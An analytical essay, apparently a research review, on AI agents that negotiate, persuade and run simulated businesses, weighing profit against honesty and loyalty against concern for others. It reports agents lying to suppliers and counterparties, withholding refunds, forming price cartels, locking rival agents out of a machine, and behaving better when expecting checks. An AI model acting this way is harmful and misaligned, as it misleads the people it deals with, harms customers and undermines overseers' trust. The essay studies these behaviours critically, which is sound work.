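|---|---|
| Both | 50% to 56% |
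| Only the seller | 58% to 70% |
| Only the buyer | 32% to 37% |
| Neither | 40% to 53% |

Economic theory predicts that an agent that knows more than its counterparty will take most of the surplus. Here the better-informed agent took only 28% to 42%, regardless of its model or role. It also scored 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, where 2 means keeping quiet without misleading anyone. The less-informed agents, which the judge model rated slightly above the midpoint for trust, earned more than the agents that misled them.

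Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happens because the better-informed agents concede towards the other side's opening offers, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. In the bicycle example, the seller's agent might know that the buyer would pay $100 but still lower its price to $58 after an opening offer of $20, which would give the buyer 70% of the surplus.

Some liars did well. One Claude Opus 4.7 agent was selling a loaf of bread and could accept as little as $1.32. It said an offer of $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time," and later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. It sold at that price and took 74% of the surplus. But Opus 4.7 sellers averaged only 46% when, as in this negotiation, neither side knew the other's limit, although they had the lowest honesty scores of any sellers.

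The researchers also plot each model's honesty against its average earnings. Opus 4.7 was the least honest, at 1.11, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B scored about 1.36, and all of them earned about half the surplus. This comparison can't tell us whether dishonesty pays. If the buyer takes a share b of the surplus, the seller takes 1 − b, so a model that plays both roles against itself earns on average

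(b + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2

in every completed deal, however much it lies. The models completed at least 97.5% of their deals in every condition, so their averages had to fall between about 0.49 and 0.50. To find out whether lying pays, one has to pair more honest agents with less honest ones. *PieArena* did this, and the agents that lied more got only slightly larger shares.

### What the training rewarded

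Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save computing time. They trained only the buyer in some runs and only the seller in others, and the untrained model played the other side. In every run, only the trained side knew both limits.

In each training step, the model negotiates 64 scenarios, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt's score is the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. The researchers then rank the 16 attempts from worst to best and give each one a weight. Without ties, the weight is

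(rank − 8.5) / 4.6

where 8.5 is the average rank and 4.6 is the standard deviation. The best attempt gets about +1.6 and the worst about −1.6. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

This formula doesn't include honesty, so training reinforces a false claim in the best attempt whether or not the claim affected the price. Ranking also doesn't reflect the size of the difference between attempts, so earning one cent more moves an attempt up a place just as earning a dollar more would.

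The researchers used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the size of each update. They then compared the trained and untrained models on the same goods with the same limits.

| Trained side and algorithm | Price shift in its favour when only it knows both limits | Price shift when both sides know both limits | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
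| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | 0.29 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.72 |

The price shifts are fractions of the surplus, so for the bicycle, a shift of 0.35 to 0.47 would be worth $21 to $28. The honesty scores come from negotiations in which only the trained side knew both limits, because the judge doesn't score those where neither side has anything to hide.

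The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the most the buyer should have paid, the equivalent of selling the bicycle for $101.50. The game's rules don't let the price exceed the buyer's own offer, so the buyer's agent must have offered more than its limit. A small model without reasoning can make that mistake. The strongest models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* never accepted a deal at a loss, so a trained seller would probably gain less against them.

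The price shifts also leave out the deals that the trained sellers lost. When only the seller knew both limits, training reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. Counting those failures, the seller's average gain was 0.31 of the surplus with GRPO and 0.18 with CISPO. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained sellers earned less than the untrained ones, by 0.10 with GRPO and 0.28 with CISPO, although they got far better prices in the deals they completed. They had apparently learned to push the price close to the buyer's limit when they knew it, and kept pushing when they didn't.

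Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices generally moved towards the seller rather than settling on an even split, and when neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43. The agents also closed fewer deals. In the paper's main text, the loss of total surplus is up to 0.14, but in the appendix that figure is for the trained seller against an untrained buyer, and the loss is 0.08 for the model trained with CISPO playing both sides. Since every completed deal shares out the whole surplus, a loss of 0.08 means eight more failures in every hundred negotiations.

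### Did the lies earn the money?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that deception "emerges from utility-maximisation alone." Their results support this to the extent that the researchers rewarded only profit and the judge found more deception. But several results suggest that the trained agents could have earned most of their profit without deceiving anyone.

When both sides know both limits, an agent can't gain by lying about its own, though it could still invent a rival offer or exaggerate the quality of the rice. The trained sellers shifted the price as much in this condition as when the buyer didn't know the seller's limit. The trained buyers shifted it about two-thirds as much as they did with the limits hidden. Deception might account for the difference, but there are other explanations. The buyers trained with the limits hidden, so they may have been better at the version they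 had practised. Untrained buyers also do badly when the limits are hidden, which left more room for improvement.

The researchers found a second clue when they repeated the buyers' training using raw scores instead of ranks. With CISPO, this halved the fall in honesty, from 0.36 to 0.18, but reduced the price shift by only an eighth, from 0.46 to 0.40. If lies had produced most of the price shift, it should have shrunk much more. With GRPO, however, the fall in honesty hardly changed (0.35 to 0.30) and the price shift dropped by a fifth, so those results don't show that buyers can keep most of the gain while deceiving much less.

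The honesty scores may partly measure hard bargaining. In one example, a jointly trained seller offers a 5 kg bag of salt for $7.00 and says it wants a fair price that benefits both parties. The untrained seller writes nearly the same message but asks for $5.50. The judge gave the untrained seller a 2 and the trained one a 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit. The trained seller's message makes no claim about its limit, though calling $7.00 fair is a stretch when it would accept $4.52. The paper prints only the first round of messages, so the seller may have lied in the second. Still, the researchers observe that the language stayed bland while the offers became extreme.

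The untrained agents' honesty scores also changed. Sellers scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower when they faced a CISPO-trained buyer, and buyers scored 0.16 to 0.20 higher when they faced a CISPO-trained seller. These changes are smaller than those in the trained agents. The untrained agents may have behaved differently in response to a different opponent, or the judge may score the same behavior differently depending on how the other agent behaves.

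Harder offers therefore seem to explain most of the trained sellers' gains, while deception may have helped the buyers somewhat. A direct test would replace the trained agent's messages with fixed pleasantries, leave its offers unchanged and measure how much of the gain remained. Even if all of it did, a company that trained an agent this way could still end up with one that misleads people, because the training could reinforce deception along with hard bargaining.

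The experiment also favours deception in some ways. Each negotiation is a one-off, and the agents remember nothing from earlier ones, so a seller can't lose later customers by lying. On the other hand, a model this small may lack the skill to lie profitably, and a more capable one might learn to.

### Training to win an audience

Deception could play a larger role in persuasion, because the agent has only words to work with. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over three kinds of audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to make the text appealing but stay true to the source.

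For each source, the model wrote two competing versions, and twenty simulated people read both and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played these people from short character descriptions, one of them based on Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each person would think of the two versions.

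A different model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for deception. The table gives the results for the text-feedback method.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Texts flagged as deceptive, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% and 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% and 6.4% |
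| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% and 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one pair of sales pitches for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while the trained model called it "soft and flexible silicone," which was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the trained model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist language also became more common in the speeches, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts.

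The paper's summary makes the trade-off look steeper than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The deception percentages are also relative increases. The 14.0% rise took the share of misleading pitches from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more among the 1,024 test products.

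Those few pitches can't explain much of Llama's success in sales. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added about 0.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, extra deception explains at most 1.3 points of the 4.9-point gain in elections and 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. These estimates assume that the judge caught most of the deception. Vague exaggerations such as "high-quality materials" might have helped the model win but been too mild for the judge to flag.

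El and Zou's results also depend on how they defined deception. For speeches and posts, they had GPT-4o flag any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. This measure would count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation but miss a false claim without a number. For sales, they had it flag conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. They checked 20 texts for each measure by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

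Real people preferred the trained model too. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But like the simulated shoppers, they saw only the descriptions. They couldn't inspect the watch and find that its case wasn't silicone, so deception carried no penalty in the experiment.

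El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models beat their untrained versions even more often than with the first audience, but deception rose less consistently. Qwen's sales pitches won 57.8% of contests, while the share of misleading pitches barely rose from 1.2%. Election disinformation didn't rise on average across both models and training methods. With the first audience, Llama's social media posts had already become more popular and less deceptive. So training for popularity sometimes increases deception, but it can also increase sales with almost no extra deception.

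### A year of running a vending machine

Both of these experiments used small models that don't reason much. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has studied much stronger ones. Its Vending-Bench gives a model a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. Suppliers may try to exploit the model, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email one another.

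Andon Labs puts models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others in charge of a business, scores them on profit and observes what they do. It doesn't train the models, and its tests can't show which part of their earlier training led to the behaviour.

Several models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it was also buying from competitors. The model got a 40% price cut, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

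Opus 4.6 also avoided paying refunds to customers and, in its review of the year, listed this among its successful strategies because it had saved hundreds of dollars. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, though it did not make false promises of refunds.

In the Arena, the models also tried to control their rivals' prices. Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor wholesale to dictate that competitor's prices. It was also the only model to start a cartel when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a July 2026 test, Opus 5 offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

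In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost them $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. If all customers buy from the cheapest of three machines, Sol goes from earning 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales to earning 64 cents on all of them, which nearly triples its profit until the others respond. Breaking the agreement hurt Sol's rivals but slightly helped customers.

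### Did cheating pay there?

Withholding refunds increases profit directly, since the model keeps money it owes and apparently loses little in the simulation for doing so. But the hundreds of dollars Opus 4.6 saved on refunds were a small part of its success, since it finished with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. It's harder to tell how much the model gained by falsely claiming loyalty to a supplier. The supplier might have given an honest customer a large discount, and nobody seems to have repeated the negotiation without the lie.

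Comparisons between models don't show a consistent advantage for cheating. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, who has an interest in it because he runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. But dataqbs' (2026) summary of a talk by Andon Labs' founders matches it.

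Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next Claude model, Opus 4.8, behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. It still joined price cartels, though less often. A post listed by Backlist, citing the model's system card, suggests that Opus 4.8 earned less because it was vulnerable to other agents that tried to exploit it. Honesty may not be the cause, since an agent that suppliers can easily cheat will lose money even if it lies to them.

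Fable 5 came next and went back to deceiving suppliers, but it still performed poorly, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. In the July Arena test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one, according to TechFeed. Even ranking the three by earnings would do little to show whether breaking agreements is profitable, because the models also differ in capability.

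The test results also conflict with Anthropic's assessment. TechFeed notes that, only days earlier, Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deceptive behaviour for Opus 5 than for its other recent models. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic used standard audits and Andon Labs put the model in a contest for money. The models in the contest also knew it was a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. That could make their behaviour less worrying, much as people do things in video games that they would never do in a shop. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models distinguish tests from real business as reliably as people do.

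Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as "scared of getting caught." If that is right, its better conduct may depend on whether it expects somebody to check.

### What the prompt asked for and what the model added

An agent that lies to a supplier may be following an instruction to win by any means, or it may have chosen to lie on its own. As far as the accounts describe them, none of the prompts or goals in these experiments included an instruction to deceive.

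| Experiment | What somebody asked the model to do | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling, by Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Bargain as a given character with a given limit | Misleading claims, and more of them after training |
| Persuasion, by El and Zou | Write an appealing text that stays true to the source | Invented details and figures |
| Vending-Bench | Finish the year with as much money as possible | Lies to suppliers, unpaid refunds and cartels |

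The persuasion experiment is the clearest case of training working against an instruction. A shop owner who tells her agent to stay truthful may still get false product descriptions if the developer has trained it on sales. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, the goal was only to make money, which left room for cheating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* therefore suggests that companies give agents explicit limits along with a profit target, such as no false claims and no price coordination. Such instructions can change what an agent does, but El and Zou's experiment suggests that they won't fully protect against training that rewards something else.

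Agents can also reach a harmful result without lying to each other. In a pricing game from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In such a market, a seller who undercuts the rest should win most of the customers, so prices should fall towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin," and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

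When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents watched a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic doesn't report profits or the number of runs for this game, so readers can't tell how often this happened or how much customers lost. The agents had no special training in pricing. Anthropic suggests that agents built on similar models tend to make the same choices, which can make it easy to collude even without talking.

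Another experiment in the study shows that profit isn't necessary for deception. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that somebody was sabotaging their work and began to fight back. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's version so that the rival's software would leave it alone. Other agents locked their competitors out of the machine.

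The agents had only a task that someone else's work prevented them from finishing, and they weren't scored on money. The result depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 ended the conflict with a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. If a blocked goal is enough to prompt deception in some models, a developer can't prevent deception just by avoiding training on profit.

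### Keeping the profit without the deception

Much of the profit doesn't seem to depend on deception, so a developer could try to train agents for profit while penalising deception. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend changing the reward, adding outside limits on dishonesty or training specifically against deception. El and Zou suggest checking for bad behaviour during training and suppressing it.

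The simplest version subtracts a penalty from the score whenever a judge catches a lie. Let g be the share of the surplus that a lie gains on average, d the chance that the judge catches it and λ the penalty. Lying then raises the agent's expected score only if

g > d × λ

When El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgments by hand, it had caught eight of the ten sales pitches that a person considered misleading. If a judge also catches 80% of lies in a negotiation, and a lie gains the agent 3% of the surplus, lying is unprofitable when the penalty for each caught lie is above about 4% of the surplus. For the bicycle, that would mean taking about $2.25 off the agent's score.

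But the agent will also learn which lies the judge misses. If it finds some that the judge catches only 10% of the time, the penalty has to rise to 0.30. A high penalty is risky when the judge also mistakes honest messages for lies. A judge that treats an ambitious offer as a lie, as GPT-5.2 may have done with the salt, would teach the agent to make softer offers, which would cost its user money. The developer could reduce this problem by having the judge read the messages without seeing the prices, but would then need another way to check claims about costs.

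More vigilant counterparties could reduce deception, because a seller would gain less by trying to fool them, and training on profit would then do less to reinforce lying. Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when a source lies to them. Each model made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The model wasn't warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by spotting contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

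Buyers may not learn to be vigilant on their own, however. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller, the seller became less honest, but the buyer became slightly more trusting. Training the buyer alone also made it more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit, and the researchers saw this effect in about ten separate runs. Developers who want buyers to resist dishonest sellers may have to reward them for spotting lies as well as for the price they pay.

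## Does caring about the other side make an agent a worse representative?

A developer who penalises lies still has to decide how much an agent should care about the other party. An honest agent can give that party's interests no weight, or it can weigh them alongside its user's. Someone disputing a hospital bill may prefer the first kind of agent, even though the second sounds nicer.

### The case for loyalty

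Suppose a patient believes that a hospital has overcharged her by $2,000. The hospital's billing department, perhaps with an AI agent of its own, gives no weight to her finances. Her agent could press for the full amount, or it could settle for $1,000 because the hospital has costs too. If it settles, she loses $1,000 because of a concern for the hospital that she never asked for and that the hospital doesn't return. She may never find out, because she sees only a $1,000 refund.

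People with money can avoid this by hiring a lawyer. But a lawyer who charges $300 an hour would use up the refund in less than seven hours, so most people with a claim of this size argue for themselves or give up. An AI agent could be the first advocate they have had. If developers make it go easy on the other side, the loss falls mostly on people who have no alternative, while the hospital can still send its lawyers.

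The legal scholar Charles Fried defended partisan advocacy by human lawyers in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He argued that a good person can put a client ahead of others who may need help more, because morality lets us favour our friends and a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose. He also argued that the law is too complicated for most people to use their rights alone, so a lawyer who helps a client do so makes her freer, even if her claim does society no good. Fried would let a lawyer help a client escape a fair debt because the deadline for suing had passed, and he blamed the legal rule for that injustice. But he would not let the lawyer lie to people or humiliate them, because the lawyer would then be wronging them personally.

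The comparison with friendship was already strained for lawyers, who represent people for pay, and it is weak for an AI model that represents thousands of strangers at once. The argument about freedom applies much better, at least to the patient, who needs help to use rights she has. It applies less well to the buyer who wants a bicycle for $45, because he has no right to that price.

Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) compares business to poker, where nobody calls a player who bluffs a liar because everyone at the table knows the rules. On this view, an agent buying a used bicycle may claim that it can't go above $60 when its real limit is $100. The argument depends on both sides knowing that bluffing is allowed. A purchasing manager knows this, but someone selling her late father's bicycle through an app may not. Carr also recognised that poker players may not mark the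 cards, and falsely claiming that the bicycle's frame is cracked seems closer to that than to bluffing.

The law of agency asks for more than loyalty. Liu tested models on five duties that a human agent owes the principal:

- loyalty, which in the test means never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit
- obedience, which means staying within the authority the principal has granted
- confidentiality about the principal's limit, weaknesses and private facts
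- candour, which includes making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf
- diligence, such as taking a complaint further when a company stonewalls

Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, and for the worst model 96% did. Many agents therefore already represent their users badly, whether or not their developers make them care about the other side.

### Kindness or incompetence?

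An agent may give money away because it cares about the other side or because it is bad at bargaining. If it does so because it cares, a market that rewards better deals will also reward agents that care less, but if it is just bad at bargaining, the market can reward better agents without rewarding indifference to other people.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine now-old models negotiate over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent was told to get the lowest price it could and reject any price above its budget.

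Some agents overspent anyway. The rate was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and 6.3% for GPT-3.5, but only 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B also had the highest rate of selling below cost, at 7.9%. Poor judgment explains these mistakes better than generosity does, because the same model was also especially likely to keep demanding discounts after the seller had named its final price, until the negotiation hit the 30-round limit.

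Buyers with bigger budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Part of this gap is probably automatic, because an agent with a budget below the retail price can't buy the product without a discount. But when the budget was 20% above the retail price, some agents paid more than the retail price. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked about the budget early, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller priced the product to match. These agents seem to have judged the price against the budget instead of the retail price, and an agent can make that mistake without any sympathy for the seller.

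The cost of a weak agent depended on whether it was buying or selling. When a weak model bought from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger one, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more than when DeepSeek-R1 played both roles. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it got 14% less. The comparison included houses, so the average price was about $1.4 million, and even 2% of that is nearly $30,000.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a different failure in the simulated market they built for *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted, and businesses' agents answered their questions and made offers. Depending on the model and the setting, the customers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. This does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good, but the customer loses out when a better one arrives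 a moment later.

Kindness to businesses doesn't explain this well either, because the businesses that answer second and third lose the sale to the first. The agents also did worse with more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives.

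Newer models did no better in a simple price negotiation. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), a buyer's agent negotiated over one product with a seller's agent whose opening price was always above the buyer's limit. The buyer's score was its share of the surplus. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal, but their scores were mostly near zero. Telling them to push for the best possible outcome raised their scores a little, by 0.12 for GPT-5.4.

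The benchmark also compared each decision with what a competent representative would have done, such as gathering information first and conceding only when better options had run out. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its purchases. In roughly 90% of theirs, the other three models made an effort but still got a bad price.

Microsoft Research didn't measure concern for the other side, but it did use Gemini 3 Flash as the seller in every negotiation, including those where Gemini was also the buyer. So the same model kept almost the whole surplus when it sold and lost almost all of it when it bought. If it simply gave weight to the other side's interests, it should have been generous in both roles. The seller's high opening price better explains the buyer's losses, since a buyer's agent may treat any price below its limit as a success.

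The supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* show a similar pattern. When copies of Qwen negotiated with each other, they were tough as buyers and soft as sellers. Equal concern for the other side wouldn't produce that difference on its own, though the buyer also knew more about demand, which may have contributed. Other losses shrank with capability. The strongest models secured 98.9% of the available surplus, before counting the cost of delay, while the weakest secured 91.0% and often signed contracts at a loss. These losses seem to reflect a difference in skill, while the way each company's models split the surplus looks more like habit.

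Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that developers train assistants to be open, agreeable and keen on consensus, and that these traits make an agent easy to exploit. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling tasks. After training, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3%. Its average score across the six tasks reached 0.627, slightly above the 0.613 of the far larger GPT-5.2.

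An agent that opens at its own target price might be trying to be fair, or it might not expect the seller to push the price up. The training rewarded better outcomes for the principal, so it could have both increased the agent's skill and reduced its concern for the other side. One result points to skill as the explanation, since Hua and colleagues found that an agent's ability to predict the other side's next move was correlated with better outcomes, while its ability to work out what the other side wanted was not.

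Poor bargaining therefore seems to explain most of the value that agents gave away in these studies. The small model's success suggests that specific training can fix this but general capability alone won't. A developer who trains away agreeableness may also make the agent less open, and so less honest with the other side.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Some models seem to give weight to another player's gains. Lu and colleagues, who trained the selfish and moral pricing agents described earlier, first had ordinary GPT-4o play simple games for points. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before making her own.

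| Player | Cooperates when moving first | Returns the other player's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4o trained to be selfish | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained to be moral | 98% | 89% |

Untrained GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs were. Lu and colleagues summarised its choices by estimating a penalty for being ahead of the other player. Each point of lead counted as much as losing 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for humans. Giving one point to a player who is behind lowers the giver's score by one and narrows the gap by two. The narrower gap is worth 2 × 0.61 = 1.22 points to GPT-4o, which more than makes up for the point given away, but only 0.48 points to humans.

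A buyer's agent with GPT-4o's preferences would choose to split the $60 surplus on the bicycle evenly, even if it could get more. The user would pay more because the agent really cared about the seller. But GPT-4o was playing for itself in these games, not for a user. The researchers also treat the estimates as a summary of its choices, since a fixed habit of cooperating would look much the same. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game, so not all language models are this generous.

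The training used only 400 worked examples for each version. Each example included the payoffs of a game, a calculation of the best choice for a selfish or a moral player, and an explanation of the reasoning. The moral player was a *homo moralis* with a moral weight of one half. Describing the two characters in a prompt didn't work nearly as well. With either description, GPT-4o still cooperated often, and its choices depended little on the payoffs.

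The moral version did respond to the payoffs. In one game, two cooperators get 45 points each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. Mutual cooperation then produces 90 points in total and one-sided defection produces 100, so always cooperating is no longer the best rule for everyone to follow. The moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this game. The selfish version was less consistent, because it always cooperated when it moved first, even though that was a bad choice given its own stated beliefs.

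The pricing experiment gives a rough idea of how much profit a firm loses by using a moral agent. The table shows profits calculated from Lu and colleagues' reported average prices and their demand formula.

| Firm's agent | Rival's agent | Firm's profit when prompts stress long-run profit | Firm's profit when prompts stress competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 31.1 | 22.4 |
| Moral | Selfish | 28.5 | 22.7 |
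| Selfish | Moral | 30.5 | 23.0 |
| Moral | Moral | 28.6 | 20.7 |

When the prompts stressed long-run profit, a firm with a moral agent earned 6% to 8% less than it would have with a selfish one, whichever agent its rival used. When the prompts stressed competition, the moral agent did slightly better against a selfish rival and 10% worse against a moral one. These differences are uncertain because each pairing had only two or three runs. Much of the money the firms lost went to customers through lower prices, so shareholders and customers would judge the moral agent differently.

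Lu and colleagues also asked the agents how willing they would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians. The selfish agent's willingness was 87.5% if the other passenger was a coworker, but 20% if it was a family member. The moral agent's was about 66% in both cases. Such impartiality is admirable in a judge, but Fried's argument starts from the idea that people may put those close to them first, and someone who hires a representative usually wants that kind of partiality.

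### The case for wider concern

The patient's argument for a loyal agent assumes that the hospital has someone to speak for it too. Lawyers make the same assumption when they defend partisan advocacy in court, where two sides argue and a judge decides. But loyalty to each party can't protect people outside the deal. A pedestrian hit by a cyclist because the bicycle had bad brakes had no agent in its sale. Customers who pay more because two pricing agents collude had no agent either. Both firms' agents may have served their principals perfectly, and representing the firms better would only make things worse for the customers.

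The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum raised a broader objection in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), arguing that a role does not usually license an act that would be wrong without it. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for the king and then for the revolutionaries who had the king killed, and who could say each time that he was only doing his job. Similarly, a lawyer who misleads someone can call it advocacy, but that person is just as misled. The lawyer's promise to the client alone doesn't justify this either, because the person on the other side never agreed to it.

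A defender of loyalty can accept most of this. Anyone may offer $45 for a bicycle without revealing that they could pay $100, so an agent needs no special permission to do the same for its user. Applbaum's objection is far more serious when an agent invents a rival offer or uses a hidden instruction to take over the seller's agent, because the user would be wrong to do these things himself. The objection supports limits on what an agent may do, but it doesn't show that the agent has a duty to want a better price for the seller.

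A developer has another reason for concern when its model represents both sides. If one Claude user saves $10 at another's expense, Anthropic's users are no better off as a group. If the two agents fail to agree on the bicycle, the group loses the whole $60.

This can be made exact. Let m be the share of counterparties who also use the developer's agent, and suppose that the agent can't tell who they are. The average effect of a deal on the developer's users is then

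principal's payoff + m × counterparty's payoff

To serve its users as a group, the developer would therefore set k, the weight on the counterparty, equal to m. Take the buyer's agent that can accept $70 or insist on $45 and risk an impasse. A loyal agent insists if the chance of success is above 55%. If 40% of sellers use the same developer's agent, k is 0.4 and the chance has to be above

(30 + 0.4 × 30) / (55 + 0.4 × 5) = 74%

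If every seller uses it, the agent should never insist.

The argument has two weaknesses. It assumes a dollar is worth the same to every user, although a tenant may need it far more than her landlord. It also requires one paying customer to make sacrifices for another. People who buy as often as they sell might agree to this in advance, because each would lose less to failed deals. Tenants who will never be landlords have less reason to agree, and they could fairly complain that the agent they hired to advocate for them was mediating instead.

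A developer that could recognise its own users might also make its agents gentle with one another and ruthless with everyone else. That would serve its users as a group even better, but it's hard to call ethical.

The argument is most convincing about waste. When m is 1, the formula scores a price of $45 the same as one of $95, so it gives no reason to pay the seller more. It counts only against tactics that destroy more value than they win. For example, the model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit on both sides closed fewer deals. A lie that persuades someone to sell a bicycle for less than it is worth to her is not wasteful in this sense if the buyer values it more than she does, so the objection to the lie must rest on something other than waste.

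### Advocacy within limits

A middle view, which keeps most of what is convincing on both sides, is that an agent should push for the best deal it can get for its user without deceiving anyone or causing serious harm. This is close to Anthropic's guidance for Claude. Fried accepted similar limits, and lawyers also answer to binding rules.

Limits work differently from a weight on the other side's payoff. An agent that gives the seller's payoff a weight of 0.5 will still mislead her whenever the buyer gains more than half of what she loses. If a false claim about the frame moves $20 from her to him, the agent counts a gain of 20 and a loss of 10, so it makes the claim. An agent with a firm rule against deception won't make it, however much the buyer would save. But it will hold out for $45 as readily as any loyal agent. It also has no reason to accept a worse book so that a stranger gets a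 better one, which the cooperative agents in Project Swap sometimes did.

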